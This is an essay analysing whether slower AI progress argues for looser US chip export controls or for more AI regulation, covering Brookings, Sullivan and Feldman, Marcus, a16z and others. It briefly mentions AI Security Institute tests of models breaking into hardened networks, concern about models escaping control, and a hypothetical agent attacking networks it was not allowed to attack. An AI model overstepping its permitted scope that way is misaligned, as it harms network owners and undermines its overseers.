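Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), published on February 26, contains the clearest version of the argument:

1. The strictest controls made sense if superintelligence was close and only American chips could produce it, because a delay of a few years would then have given the United States a permanent lead.
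2. Scaling "seems to have hit a wall", so superintelligence is not close.
3. Strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.
4. Chinese companies are building good models anyway.
5. So a more relaxed policy is reasonable.

The author was answering Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. Their article appeared in Foreign Affairs that January, and Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints it. Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau, whether a rival can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. They spell out a role for export controls in the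 four worlds where China is racing:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence is achievable** | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" | Controls are almost useless if China has good chips of its own, and otherwise buy time |
| **Progress reaches limits** | Controls remain valuable for slowing China down | Controls help less and could even backfire |

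The commentary quotes the advice for the top left of this table and infers that controls lose most of their purpose without superintelligence. But Sullivan and Feldman also considered a plateau, and concluded that controls would "remain valuable" if catching up was hard. In their framework, a plateau alone doesn't justify giving up controls, but it does weaken the case for the strictest ones, which is closer to the commentary's own conclusion. Their framework doesn't settle whether the H200 should be banned, particularly as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips were still banned.

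The government did not use the plateau argument to justify its January rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the rule was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). After GPT-5's launch, Sacks and Krishnan had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, but the rule contains no such forecast.

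### Had AI reached a plateau in February 2026?

The commentary does not cite any measurement of the pace of progress. It cites modest gains on selected tests, and industry analysts who call the leading models commodities because customers can hardly tell them apart. That similarity is evidence that the models have converged, which could happen without progress slowing.

METR's time horizon estimates, though uncertain, suggested that progress had not plateaued. They had roughly doubled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and kept rising after the commentary appeared.

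The author expected future progress to come from useful applications, and cited Anthropic's improved coding tool, Claude Code, as an example. That example fits poorly with a plateau. If a coding tool improves because its model can do more of the work, the model has become more capable.

The commentary's title makes a weaker claim, that superintelligence isn't imminent, which was easier to defend. In early 2026 a careful reader could have accepted METR's figures and still doubted that superintelligence was near. But a case for looser controls based on this claim depends entirely on the assumption that only superintelligence could justify strict ones.

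### What else the controls are for

The commentary relies on the historian Chris Miller for the origins of the controls. Miller wrote that the "real cause" of the 2022 rules was that White House staff had concluded advanced chips would drive progress in AI, and that scaling laws made them worry about China's access. This is good evidence that officials cared about the pace of AI, but not that they were thinking only of superintelligence. The rules came out the month before ChatGPT, and by the commentary's own account, talk of superintelligence took off after ChatGPT's release.

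In its official justification for the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. A year later, the bureau (2023) listed military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and facial recognition. The tightened rules (Federal Register, 2023) also stated that China wanted advanced chips for AI that would help it overtake American military power. None of these purposes requires superintelligence, and models that had stopped improving could still serve them.

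A weakness of these reasons is that an army can run a radar program or a facial recognition system on fairly few chips, which smugglers could supply. Controls on hundreds of thousands of chips matter more for uses that need a very large amount of computing power, such as training the best models or running a great many copies of them.

The number of copies is where a plateau has its least obvious effect. An article in Foreign Affairs puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and the Chinese share at about 10%, a ratio of seven to one. Suppose each country put the same fraction of its computing into one training run. On the 2020 scaling law, the Chinese model's loss would be higher by a factor of

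7^0.05 ≈ 1.10

or about 10%. Loss is only a rough guide to capability, but a seventh of the computing plainly doesn't make a model seven times worse. Running models is different. If both countries had equally good and equally efficient models, the United States could run seven copies for every Chinese one.

Diminishing returns therefore support the commentary when it comes to training, because extra chips would improve China's best model only slightly. But they don't reduce the value of chips for running models. If chip sales raised China's computing power by half and the American total stayed the same, the American advantage would fall from seven to one to about 4.7 to one. In a complete plateau, with both sides using equally good models, the number of copies each side could run would be one of the few advantages left.

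Computer intrusion shows why the number of chips could matter during a plateau. In the AI Security Institute's tests of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in used about $50 of computing. At that price, $1 million pays for 20,000 attempts. Real networks have defenders and most attempts would presumably fail, but an attacker with more chips could make more attempts, and a defender with more chips could search for more weaknesses to repair. Anyone who cites a plateau in favour of selling the H200 therefore needs to explain why China's capacity to run models wouldn't matter, though this doesn't prove that the sales were a mistake.

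### Chinese chips are a better argument

The commentary's most useful evidence is unrelated to a plateau: DeepSeek and Alibaba developed highly capable open models despite the controls, and another Chinese company, Zhipu, built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips. According to the commentary, GLM-5 programs about as well as Anthropic's tools and costs much less than comparable American models.

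If Chinese chips are good enough to replace American ones, export controls sacrifice American sales without holding China back. Sullivan and Feldman accept that even in a world where superintelligence is achievable, chip controls would become "essentially useless" if China had a viable alternative to American hardware. Someone could therefore believe that AI is progressing very fast and still oppose the controls.

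But one successful model shows only that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, not how many such chips China can make or what they cost to use. Chinese companies have kept seeking American chips. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months and that demand for computing power was growing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Smuggling is a sign that people can evade the controls, but also that buyers don't consider Chinese chips good enough.

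Progress by Chinese companies is also hard to interpret because, as Sullivan and Feldman note, tightening the controls makes catching up harder and loosening them makes it easier. A good Chinese model trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips would be a reason for better enforcement, but one trained on Huawei's chips, as GLM-5 was, is a reason to doubt that enforcement would achieve much.

The commentary's commercial premise, that looser controls would keep American suppliers in the Chinese market, has fared worse. The Chinese government then held back large-scale imports, and Nvidia's guidance to investors in November 2026 included no H200 sales to China. China was apparently willing to give up some computing power in the short run to build its own industry. The author had recognized this risk, noting that China's import conditions served its push for self-reliance. American policy seems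 to have had less influence over the market than either side assumed.

### What Nvidia has argued

Huang had lobbied for months before the January rule. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as reported in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang resigned in November and was reinstated the same month, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

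On December 3, Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, mainly about smuggling. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), set out three principles: the world's AI should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers, and open models are important for innovation. He added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply. He did not claim in the statement that AI is slowing down or speeding up.

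Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, but it has a larger one in people believing that AI will keep improving, since that belief is a large part of why its customers elsewhere buy so many chips. Telling senators that progress had stalled would have undermined Nvidia's sales, so it isn't surprising that Huang based his case on American leadership instead.

That argument has some merit. Sullivan and Feldman also want American systems to spread abroad, especially if superintelligence is out of reach. But they were mostly thinking of allies and countries that might otherwise buy from China. Selling chips to Chinese developers also helps them build models that compete with American ones in those countries. Whether the sales strengthen the United States depends on how much Chinese developers would come to rely on Nvidia, and Beijing has been working to prevent that reliance.

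Senators questioned Huang's motives. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his statement, Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China.

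### Supporters of controls have interests too

A forecast of imminent superintelligence suits supporters of export controls as much as a claim of a plateau suits their opponents. Sullivan helped to design the controls, so when he called the H200 decision "nuts" he was also defending his own record. He told *The New York Times* that China's leaders couldn't "believe their luck", but they then restricted imports of the chip.

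American AI companies also gain from the controls. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the restrictions raised the value of American firms "by constraining their strongest competitors". When the head of an American AI company predicts AGI within a few years and asks for tighter controls on China, the forecast deserves as much scrutiny as a claim by Nvidia.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to people working on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), who had proposed governing AI by restricting computing hardware. It also accuses Washington think tanks of supporting the policy uncritically. If that history is right, it helps explain why scaling mattered so much to the policy's designers, but it doesn't settle whether chips give China a military advantage.

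Supporters of export controls often leave out a premise of their own. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", which is true only if the leader can stay ahead. Sullivan and Feldman treat a lead that nobody can close as an extreme case, and rivals catch up easily in two of their four worlds with superintelligence. They also say that a close race to superintelligence would raise the risk of accidents, and that the two countries might need to agree on mutual restraint. Anyone who uses the forecast to justify tighter controls should take that advice seriously too.

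One can argue for export controls without forecasting AI progress. In *The Tech High Ground*, written later in 2026, Sullivan called technology in general the "central front" of competition with China. The government's latest tightening of controls did not depend on a forecast either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips" but gives no date for superintelligence. It says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the existing restrictions.

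Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing policies that work in several possible futures, and checking which ones a government could reverse if it guessed wrong. If a government sells chips because it expects a plateau, it can later stop selling them but can't recover those it has already delivered. It could instead keep its controls and relax them later, though by then Chinese customers may have switched to Huawei for good. Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it wanted them to switch whatever Washington decided, which makes keeping controls unnecessarily look somewhat less harmful than the Brookings commentary assumed.

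## Can a slowdown be a reason to regulate more?

The Brookings commentary used slower progress as a reason for looser rules. Other Americans have accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that AI progress is slowing, and have called for more regulation. Some think a slowdown gives legislators time to prepare for a danger that is still coming. Others think it proves the industry's promises false, so governments should stop giving AI companies favourable treatment based on those promises.

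### Time to prepare

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* on November 20, 2024, in response to that month's reports of disappointing new models. The Center doubted that scaling was failing. Scaling laws predict what a developer gets for a given investment, so a weak model is evidence against them only if the developer invested enough, and no company had disclosed how much data, electricity or computing it had used. The Center also suspected Sutskever's motives, because his new company was too small to outspend OpenAI and so he stood to benefit from arguing that clever methods mattered more than money.

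The point about missing data was sound, and it applied again to GPT-5, which was not a hundredfold increase as earlier versions had been. The Center also argued that the scaling laws would still hold if investors stopped paying for larger models. This is true but matters little for policy, because a shortage of money would delay a dangerous model just as a flatter scaling curve would. The statement did not discuss reasoning models, which were a large part of why progress continued.

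The Center then supposed that the reports were right:

1. Superintelligence will probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028.
2. The United States is not ready for it, and nobody knows how to make it safe.
3. Getting ready will take nearly all the extra time.
4. So Congress should pass safety legislation now.

The dates are based on an extrapolation by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. According to the Center, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times the resources of GPT-2, and another 10,000-fold increase should produce a model that can do the work of top engineers and AI researchers. Under the 2020 scaling law, 10,000 times the computation multiplies the loss by 10,000^−0.05, or 0.63, but we can't tell from that figure whether the model could do research.

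The whole argument depends on the third step, which the title only implies with the words "barely enough time". Suppose it is the end of 2024 and preparing takes three years. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, Congress has to start at once. If it arrives in 2035, Congress could start in 2032, so the slowdown is a reason to wait. If preparing takes ten years instead, Congress has to start at once for a 2035 arrival, and ordinary legislation is already far too late for a 2028 arrival. The Center didn't estimate how long preparation would take, so a reader can't tell which situation Congress was in.

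The Center has a reasonable defence. Nobody knows how long the research will take or when superintelligence will arrive, so an early start guards against being wrong about either. Even if the research isn't finished in time, three years of it would be better than none. But this defence supports an early start whatever the pace of AI progress, so it doesn't make the slowdown a reason for one.

### Complacency during a lull

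Leicht warned in August 2024 that politicians lose interest during a lull. He also thought companies would press for weaker safeguards to restart progress. He expected a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, in which lawmakers who had heard alarming forecasts would treat a lull as proof that the forecasters were wrong and ignore their later proposals.

In Washington, Sacks declared the doomers' narratives wrong after GPT-5. When a co-creator of *AI 2027* moved the scenario's dates later, Krishnan was angry at having been sold what Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called "a bill of goods". Leicht wanted advocates to avoid predictions like the Center's own forecast of 2027 or 2028. He advised them to hedge and to mention the possibility of plateaus themselves.

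State politicians behaved differently. New York's governor signed a weakened version of the RAISE Act four months after GPT-5's launch. A perceived slowdown can therefore lead to complacency, but does not always do so. Officials who already disliked regulation may simply have used the launch to support their position.

Leicht also worried that chips would get cheaper during a lull. If the price of computing halved every two years, for example, a new method arriving after a six-year lull would find developers able to buy eight times as much computing for the same money. He expected prices to keep falling because many industries buy chips. Such a fall may be less likely now that AI companies are such large customers, since a slump in AI could also slow investment in better chips. A new method might also bring different risks, which safeguards designed for language models might not address.

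For this reason Leicht asked for expert regulators instead of detailed safety rules. That request suits a slowdown better than the Center's, because if the next important models worked quite differently, a skilled agency would still be useful but a detailed standard might not be.

### False promises and favourable treatment

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has long predicted that scaling would disappoint. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025), an essay for *The New York Times*, he argued that GPT-5 had proved him right and called for "a rethink of government policies and investments". His argument runs roughly as follows:

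1. Governments regulated AI companies very lightly and supported them because they expected enormous advances.
2. Scaling has run out of steam, and AGI by 2027 is now unlikely.
3. So the favourable treatment has lost its justification.
4. Congress should legislate on the costs that companies impose on everyone else.

He listed misinformation, deepfakes, low-quality AI content, cybercrime, copyright infringement, damage to mental health and energy use. He also wanted public money for other kinds of research, such as systems that combine language models with explicit logical rules.

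His evidence for the second step was uneven. Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and, he wrote, was only moderately better. That comparison is relevant to scaling, although "moderately" is a judgment and diminishing returns would predict a similar result. GPT-5, which he also cited, was a poor test of scaling.

The link between the first step and the third is weaker. Sacks and Krishnan agreed with Marcus that AGI was not imminent, but they continued to oppose strict regulation. Their reasons included competition with China and fear of concentrated power, which still apply when a model disappoints. If officials had favoured the industry only because they expected AGI, the disappointment of GPT-5 should have changed their policy.

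Most of the harms on Marcus's list don't depend on the second step. A deepfake can ruin someone's reputation whether or not AGI is close. The slowdown helps his argument by weakening an objection to regulation. A company may claim that regulation would delay a technology that will cure diseases and secure American power, but this claim is less persuasive if the technology isn't coming soon. The case for regulation still has to rest on the harms.

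Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, thinks governments shouldn't wait for exaggerated promises about AI to fail. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025), he argues that politicians may cut clean energy, education or climate monitoring because they expect AI to solve problems in those areas later. If superintelligence then fails to appear, the cuts will already have done damage. This is a good reason to examine forecasts before spending money on them, though governments also make such cuts for other reasons.

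Marcus's support for regulation predates GPT-5. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he proposed a federal agency that would review AI systems before release and monitor them afterwards, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. In written answers the following month, he called the speed of AI compared with government "the fundamental challenge" (Marcus, 2023, *Replies to Senate Queries*). Two years later, he asked for legislation because AI had improved less than promised. The two positions are compatible, because a technology can spread fast while improving slowly, but an agency that reviews every new model has more to do if new models bring new abilities.

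Marcus also doesn't think AGI is very far away. In a 2025 reply on X, he said that he might agree with someone who expected it in 8 to 15 years, but that four years seemed "awfully unlikely". The longer range would put AGI between about 2033 and 2040, close to the Center's date for superintelligence if progress slowed. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he blames people who oversold AI for making its developers too powerful, but he shares their wish to prepare for the future. He could therefore make the Center's argument as well as his own, with a similar timeline.

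### Bubble claims in Washington

American politicians have more often claimed that investors are paying far more for AI than it will earn. This is different from claiming that progress is slowing, because a company can build better models every year and still go bankrupt if its rivals match them and prices collapse. By November 2026 Marcus himself was relying mainly on this claim about investment. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he acknowledged an argument that AI was improving but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment.

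**Rescues and subsidies.** OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees for AI infrastructure. On November 5 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the government could provide a "backstop" for financing chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said the next day that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, saying that there were at least five major companies and "if one fails, others will take its place", Quartz reported. He had cited the similarity between rival models that August to counter fears of a take-off, and it now also supported his case against rescuing any one company.

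In a letter of November 18, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks whether the administration planned to support OpenAI, which had lost more than three dollars for every dollar it made in the first half of the year. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told a House hearing the same day that Congress should not consider a bailout if the "bubble" burst, according to Johnson's (2025) *Ocasio-Cortez Says We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout of AI Industry*. Johnson also quotes Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who argued that government contracts and looser rules already amounted to a bailout.

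In a letter to Altman the following January, Warren (2026) put the gap between OpenAI's spending commitments and its revenue at up to $300 billion. The company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, for a total of $1.1 trillion. She left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2026 and 2027. Including it would reduce the gap to about $210 billion, but revenue also has to cover staff and other expenses, so the shortfall could be larger. Warren did not argue that the models had stopped improving, and she called American leadership in AI critical.

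In October 2026, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution against bailouts of AI companies. *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (Congressional Progressive Caucus, 2026) lists 11 other Democrats who joined them. The resolution (Casar, 2026) also opposes "exceptional regulatory support" for failing companies. It states that one AI company was worth about 16% of American GDP, whereas the leading technology company of the 1990s never reached 6%. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) explains that the resolution is nonbinding and would leave failing companies to bankruptcy. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), the conservative commentator Bolt urged Republicans to adopt the same position.

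Refusing a bailout makes sense at any pace of progress, because healthy rivals can buy a failed company's data centres if AI keeps improving, and there is less worth saving if it doesn't. The harder objection is that a government should step in to stop financial damage spreading, and the case for doing so grows with the size of the threat. Ocasio-Cortez warned of "2008-style threats to economic stability", which strengthens that objection. The resolution proposes supporting the people a crash would harm instead of the companies.

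In testimony to a House subcommittee, Slocum (2025) warned against relying on the industry's "short-term guesstimates" of demand to build power plants and grid connections for data centres. If the demand failed to appear, households could end up paying for equipment nobody needed. This argument depends on a forecast of electricity use rather than of AI progress, since AI could keep improving while more efficient chips reduced the power each task needs.

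Campaigners for a complete halt to data centre construction have mostly relied on reasons other than a slowdown in AI progress. The letter described in Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) cites energy, water and household bills. By June 2026 more than 520 organisations had joined a renewed appeal, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, as the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* notes. Their plan would pressure companies only while they are desperate to build, so it works best if the boom continues.

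**State laws.** In 2025 Marcus and eight state legislators opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters of the ban argued that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the United States in its race with China. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues replied that American and Chinese companies were building much the same models from much the same data, so any lead would be small and brief, and that the modest cost of regulation would not change the result. They added that generative AI had yet to make a net profit.

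Convergence, like a plateau in other arguments, made speed seem less valuable here. This is a fair reply to the claim that one state law could lose the race. But two countries can be level because both are advancing quickly, so convergence alone doesn't show that a burden on one of them would be harmless. The claim that the burden was small mattered more, and the letter supported it by pointing out that the companies were rich and that China had caught up despite having far more national regulation of AI than the United States. The letter also called AI "a rapidly evolving technology", which is compatible with convergence if both countries' models are improving quickly.

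### Can AI be both overhyped and dangerous?

AI can be both overhyped and dangerous, though opponents of regulation sometimes treat the two claims as contradictory. A product is overhyped if it does less than advertised, and dangerous if it can cause serious harm. For example, a drug marketed as a cure might not work and might also damage the liver.

Some harms come from systems that are too weak for the job people give them. For example, a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, or a company fires experienced staff and finds that the software can't replace them. Hype makes such harms worse by persuading people to trust a system too much. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, focuses on this kind of harm in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026). He dismisses the idea of rogue AI but worries about errors, young people losing skills and a financial crash. *Govern or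 Be Governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) recounts a similar point Marcus made about reliability, that few people would fly with a company that wanted less regulation so it could innovate.

Better models don't always reduce this kind of harm. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake in every 100 uses, and people use it a million times a year. It makes 10,000 serious mistakes a year. If a new version makes one in every 1,000 uses but people use it 20 million times a year, the number doubles to 20,000.

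Other harms, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping a novice to make a biological weapon, require capable systems. Someone who says that language models merely repeat their training data can't also warn, without further explanation, that the models will soon outwit security experts. Marcus comes close to this difficulty in the *Times* essay, where he called the models "souped-up statistical regurgitation machines" and included cybercrime on his list of harms. He can reply that criminals rely more on volume than on skill and can use crude tools to send millions of fraudulent messages. That argument applies much better to fraud than to the AI Security Institute's tests of 2026, in which models broke into a hardened network unaided.

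The most worrying AI systems may be both capable and unreliable. An agent that can break into networks is more dangerous if it misunderstands which ones it is allowed to attack. Marcus's warnings in autumn 2026 fit this combination better than his essay from the year before. Amid concern about models escaping control, he told PBS that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026)). A week later, he predicted that AI would lead to deaths, as reported in Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

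### What would count against regulating?

In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), Said Kaymakci, a consultant who had believed in OpenAI's promises, argues that Congress should act whether or not AI progress has stalled. He writes that GPT-5 revealed a plateau, so misleading claims about AGI threaten investors and the wider economy. He calls the other possibility, that OpenAI really is approaching AGI, "even more alarming."

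An argument of this form can be perfectly valid. If a law is worth having whether progress is fast or slow, it is worth having. But then GPT-5's performance is irrelevant, and citing it adds nothing. A little arithmetic also limits what such an advocate can claim. Let p be the chance that progress is fast, and let F and S be the value of a particular law if progress turns out fast or slow. Before anyone knows which, the law's expected value is

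p × F + (1 − p) × S

If fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a law would be worth 10 under fast progress and 4 under slow progress, its expected value is 7. News of a slowdown lowers that value to 4, so the law is still worth passing, but the case for it is weaker. A slowdown strengthens the case only if the law is worth more when progress is slow, for instance because a law passed during fast progress would come too late to help. News of fast progress must then weaken the case, so nobody can consistently say that both kinds of news make the same law more necessary.

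Kaymakci partly avoids this problem because he wants different laws for different dangers. Truthful advertising and notice before a company withdraws a model would help customers even during a plateau. A federal board with the power to recall dangerous systems would matter more if AGI were close. Since legislators can't do everything at once, evidence about the pace of AI progress should affect which of these they do first. His change of mind was also due in good part to how OpenAI had treated its customers, which is evidence about the company rather than about AI progress.

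Opponents of regulation can make the same mistake. If they argue that slow progress makes a law unnecessary and that fast progress makes it obsolete before it takes effect, no evidence about the pace of progress can change their conclusion either.

The Center, Leicht, Marcus and Kaymakci did not say what would lead them to want less regulation, but their reasons suggest some answers:

| Advocate | Main reason for more law | What should weaken the case |
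|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Superintelligence is coming and nobody is ready | Strong evidence that it is many decades away, or that making it safe is quick and easy |
| Leicht | Regulators will be unprepared when progress resumes | Agencies that already have the expertise, or a lull followed by only gradual progress |
| Marcus | Companies leave the public to pay for their harms | Fewer harms, or companies that reliably pay for them |
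| Kaymakci | Customers and investors depend on companies they can't check | Independent audits and firm contracts that already protect them |

The Center said it would change its forecast if data showed that a developer had greatly increased its resources and got little in return. But such data would only have moved superintelligence to the mid-2030s, and the Center's recommendation for that case was already the same. Marcus has also limited what could persuade him to accept less regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but rejects liability as a substitute for regulation. Evidence that AI was causing less harm would therefore be most likely to satisfy him. More reliable models would cause fewer errors per use, and by his own account GPT-5 already made things up less often than its predecessors.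 But the same improvement would make the models more useful to criminals, so he could reasonably want lighter rules for chatbots and stricter ones for computer security at the same time.

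## Do advocates change their account of progress from one fight to the next?

Advocates who want the same law whatever the evidence have an incentive to describe AI progress as fast or slow depending on who is listening. It is easy to accuse someone of this, because most people active in AI policy have talked about the pace of progress many times, and two remarks taken out of context can look inconsistent when they aren't.

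### What would count as a reversal

A speaker has reversed their account of progress only if all of the following are true:

1. The same person made both statements, or the same organisation made both officially.
2. Both statements are about the same quantity, such as training computation, scores on a test or the date of AGI.
3. They cover overlapping periods.
4. They can't both be true.
5. No new evidence appeared in between that would justify the change.

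This invented case meets all five conditions. In May, a lobbyist tells a committee on AI safety that the length of task the best models can complete will hardly grow over the next year. In June, although no new models or studies have come out, the same lobbyist tells a committee on energy that this length will grow tenfold by the following spring, so the country needs more power stations.

A change of policy position doesn't show that an advocate has changed their account of AI progress, because someone can support one bill and oppose another while believing the same thing about AI. A change in the account wouldn't prove dishonesty either, since people also get confused or read out what a colleague wrote for them.

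A larger change in a forecast takes more evidence to justify. Suppose a speaker gives an 80% chance that progress will stay fast, which is odds of 4 to 1. Then a disappointing model comes out, which is twice as likely if progress is slowing as if it is staying fast. The odds fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. To go from 80% to 20%, the speaker would need evidence that is 16 times as likely if progress is slowing. Someone who made that change after one disappointing model would be overreacting at best.

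### Andreessen Horowitz's letter and podcast

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI companies when it opposed SB 1047, California's safety bill for frontier models. In its letter of August 2, 2024, the firm quoted an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training computation was growing "at a rate of 4.1x per year". It expected the number of models covered by the bill to at least triple within the year, and said it was a "virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups.

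Three months later, the firm's founders instead described a slowdown. On a podcast released on November 5, Marc Andreessen said that OpenAI's model had been far ahead two years earlier but that six models were now level and "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", Observer reported. Ben Horowitz compared the gains between OpenAI's successive models and concluded that "we've really slowed down in terms of the amount of improvement".

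The two accounts can both be true. At the letter's rate, training computation grows in two years by a factor of

4.1² ≈ 16.8

or about 17. On the 2020 scaling law, 17 times the computation multiplies a model's loss by 17^−0.05, or 0.87, which is a cut of only 13%. The letter was about how much computing developers put into training, and the podcast was about how much better the resulting models were. An investor could watch the first figure soar and still be underwhelmed by the second. Since the bill's threshold counted operations and dollars, a model could cross it without being any better than its predecessor.

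The two statements therefore fail the test, because they are about different quantities. They also came from different people. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, signed the letter, and a notice on the firm's website attributes podcast remarks to the individuals who make them. But that notice is mainly a warning to investors, and it would be odd to separate the two founders entirely from their firm's position.

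New evidence doesn't explain the change of tone. Horowitz's comparison ended with GPT-4, released in March 2023, so he could have made the same point in August 2024. The main model release between then and the podcast, OpenAI's o1-preview, suggested that there was a new way to make progress. The press reports of disappointing results that Sparks discussed in late November came out after the podcast, although investors may well hear of such results before journalists do.

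The statements are harder to reconcile as forecasts. Companies multiply their training budgets because they expect better models. If models had reached a ceiling, companies would eventually stop buying so much computing, and fewer startups would cross the threshold. The founders' view in November was therefore a reason to doubt the firm's "virtual certainty" in August.

The firm had weak grounds for that certainty anyway. It relied partly on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If a startup with a fixed budget got twice as much computing every two years, it would need more than 13 years to go from 10^24 operations to the bill's 10^26. If its computing grew 4.1 times a year, it would need a little over three years, but only if its spending kept pace with that of the largest companies. The firm also counted at least three existing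 models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1. But the passage it quoted from the bill applied that threshold to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the three models had passed it in their original training.

A legislator who read only the letter would have concluded that AI was advancing too fast for a fixed threshold. They might have asked for one that rose over time, and they might have worried about what 17 times as much computing would produce. Someone who heard only the podcast would have thought that the models had little room to improve, so a law about much more powerful ones could wait. Each impression supplies an argument against a law like SB 1047 but leaves out something that weakens that argument. A speaker can mislead people in this way without contradicting themselves, and the five conditions won't detect it.

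There is little sign that the firm used the ceiling remark in lobbying. The remark can't have affected Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which came five weeks before the podcast. It apparently came in an episode about AI policy. In *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) presented that episode as following a joint statement with Microsoft. The statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), was published four days earlier and doesn't mention a ceiling. It calls AI "the most consequential innovation we have seen in a generation" and supports regulation only where its benefits exceed its costs, with a focus on people who misuse AI.

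Other policy papers from a16z use similar reasoning. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* bases its case on "evidence-based risk" and the harm new laws would do to competition. The firm's recommendations for the White House's AI action plan welcomed officials' interest in what a16z called the technology's "enormous potential". *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress to protect the country against "catastrophic cyber and national security risks" and to set a national standard for transparency about models. If the firm had been relying on a ceiling on AI progress, it would have had little reason to bring up catastrophic risks.

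### Asking Congress for power stations

Companies have a reason to tell legislators that AI is about to transform everything when they want electricity, and to play it down when they want to avoid safety duties. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, addressed both subjects within a few weeks in 2025. He no longer ran an AI developer, but he spoke for the industry ("we believe as an industry") and was investing in fusion power.

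In March 2025 Schmidt published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. According to Fortune (2025), they warned the United States against a government-backed rush to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project and proposed deterrence, transparency and international cooperation instead.

On April 9, Schmidt told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the AI revolution was "under hyped", according to *Transcript* (Iyer, 2025). He said some people expected human-level AI within three to four years and that superintelligence could follow "within a decade". He argued that it was "crucial that America get there first", so the industry needed energy of every kind, quickly, and only light-touch regulation of cyber and biological threats.

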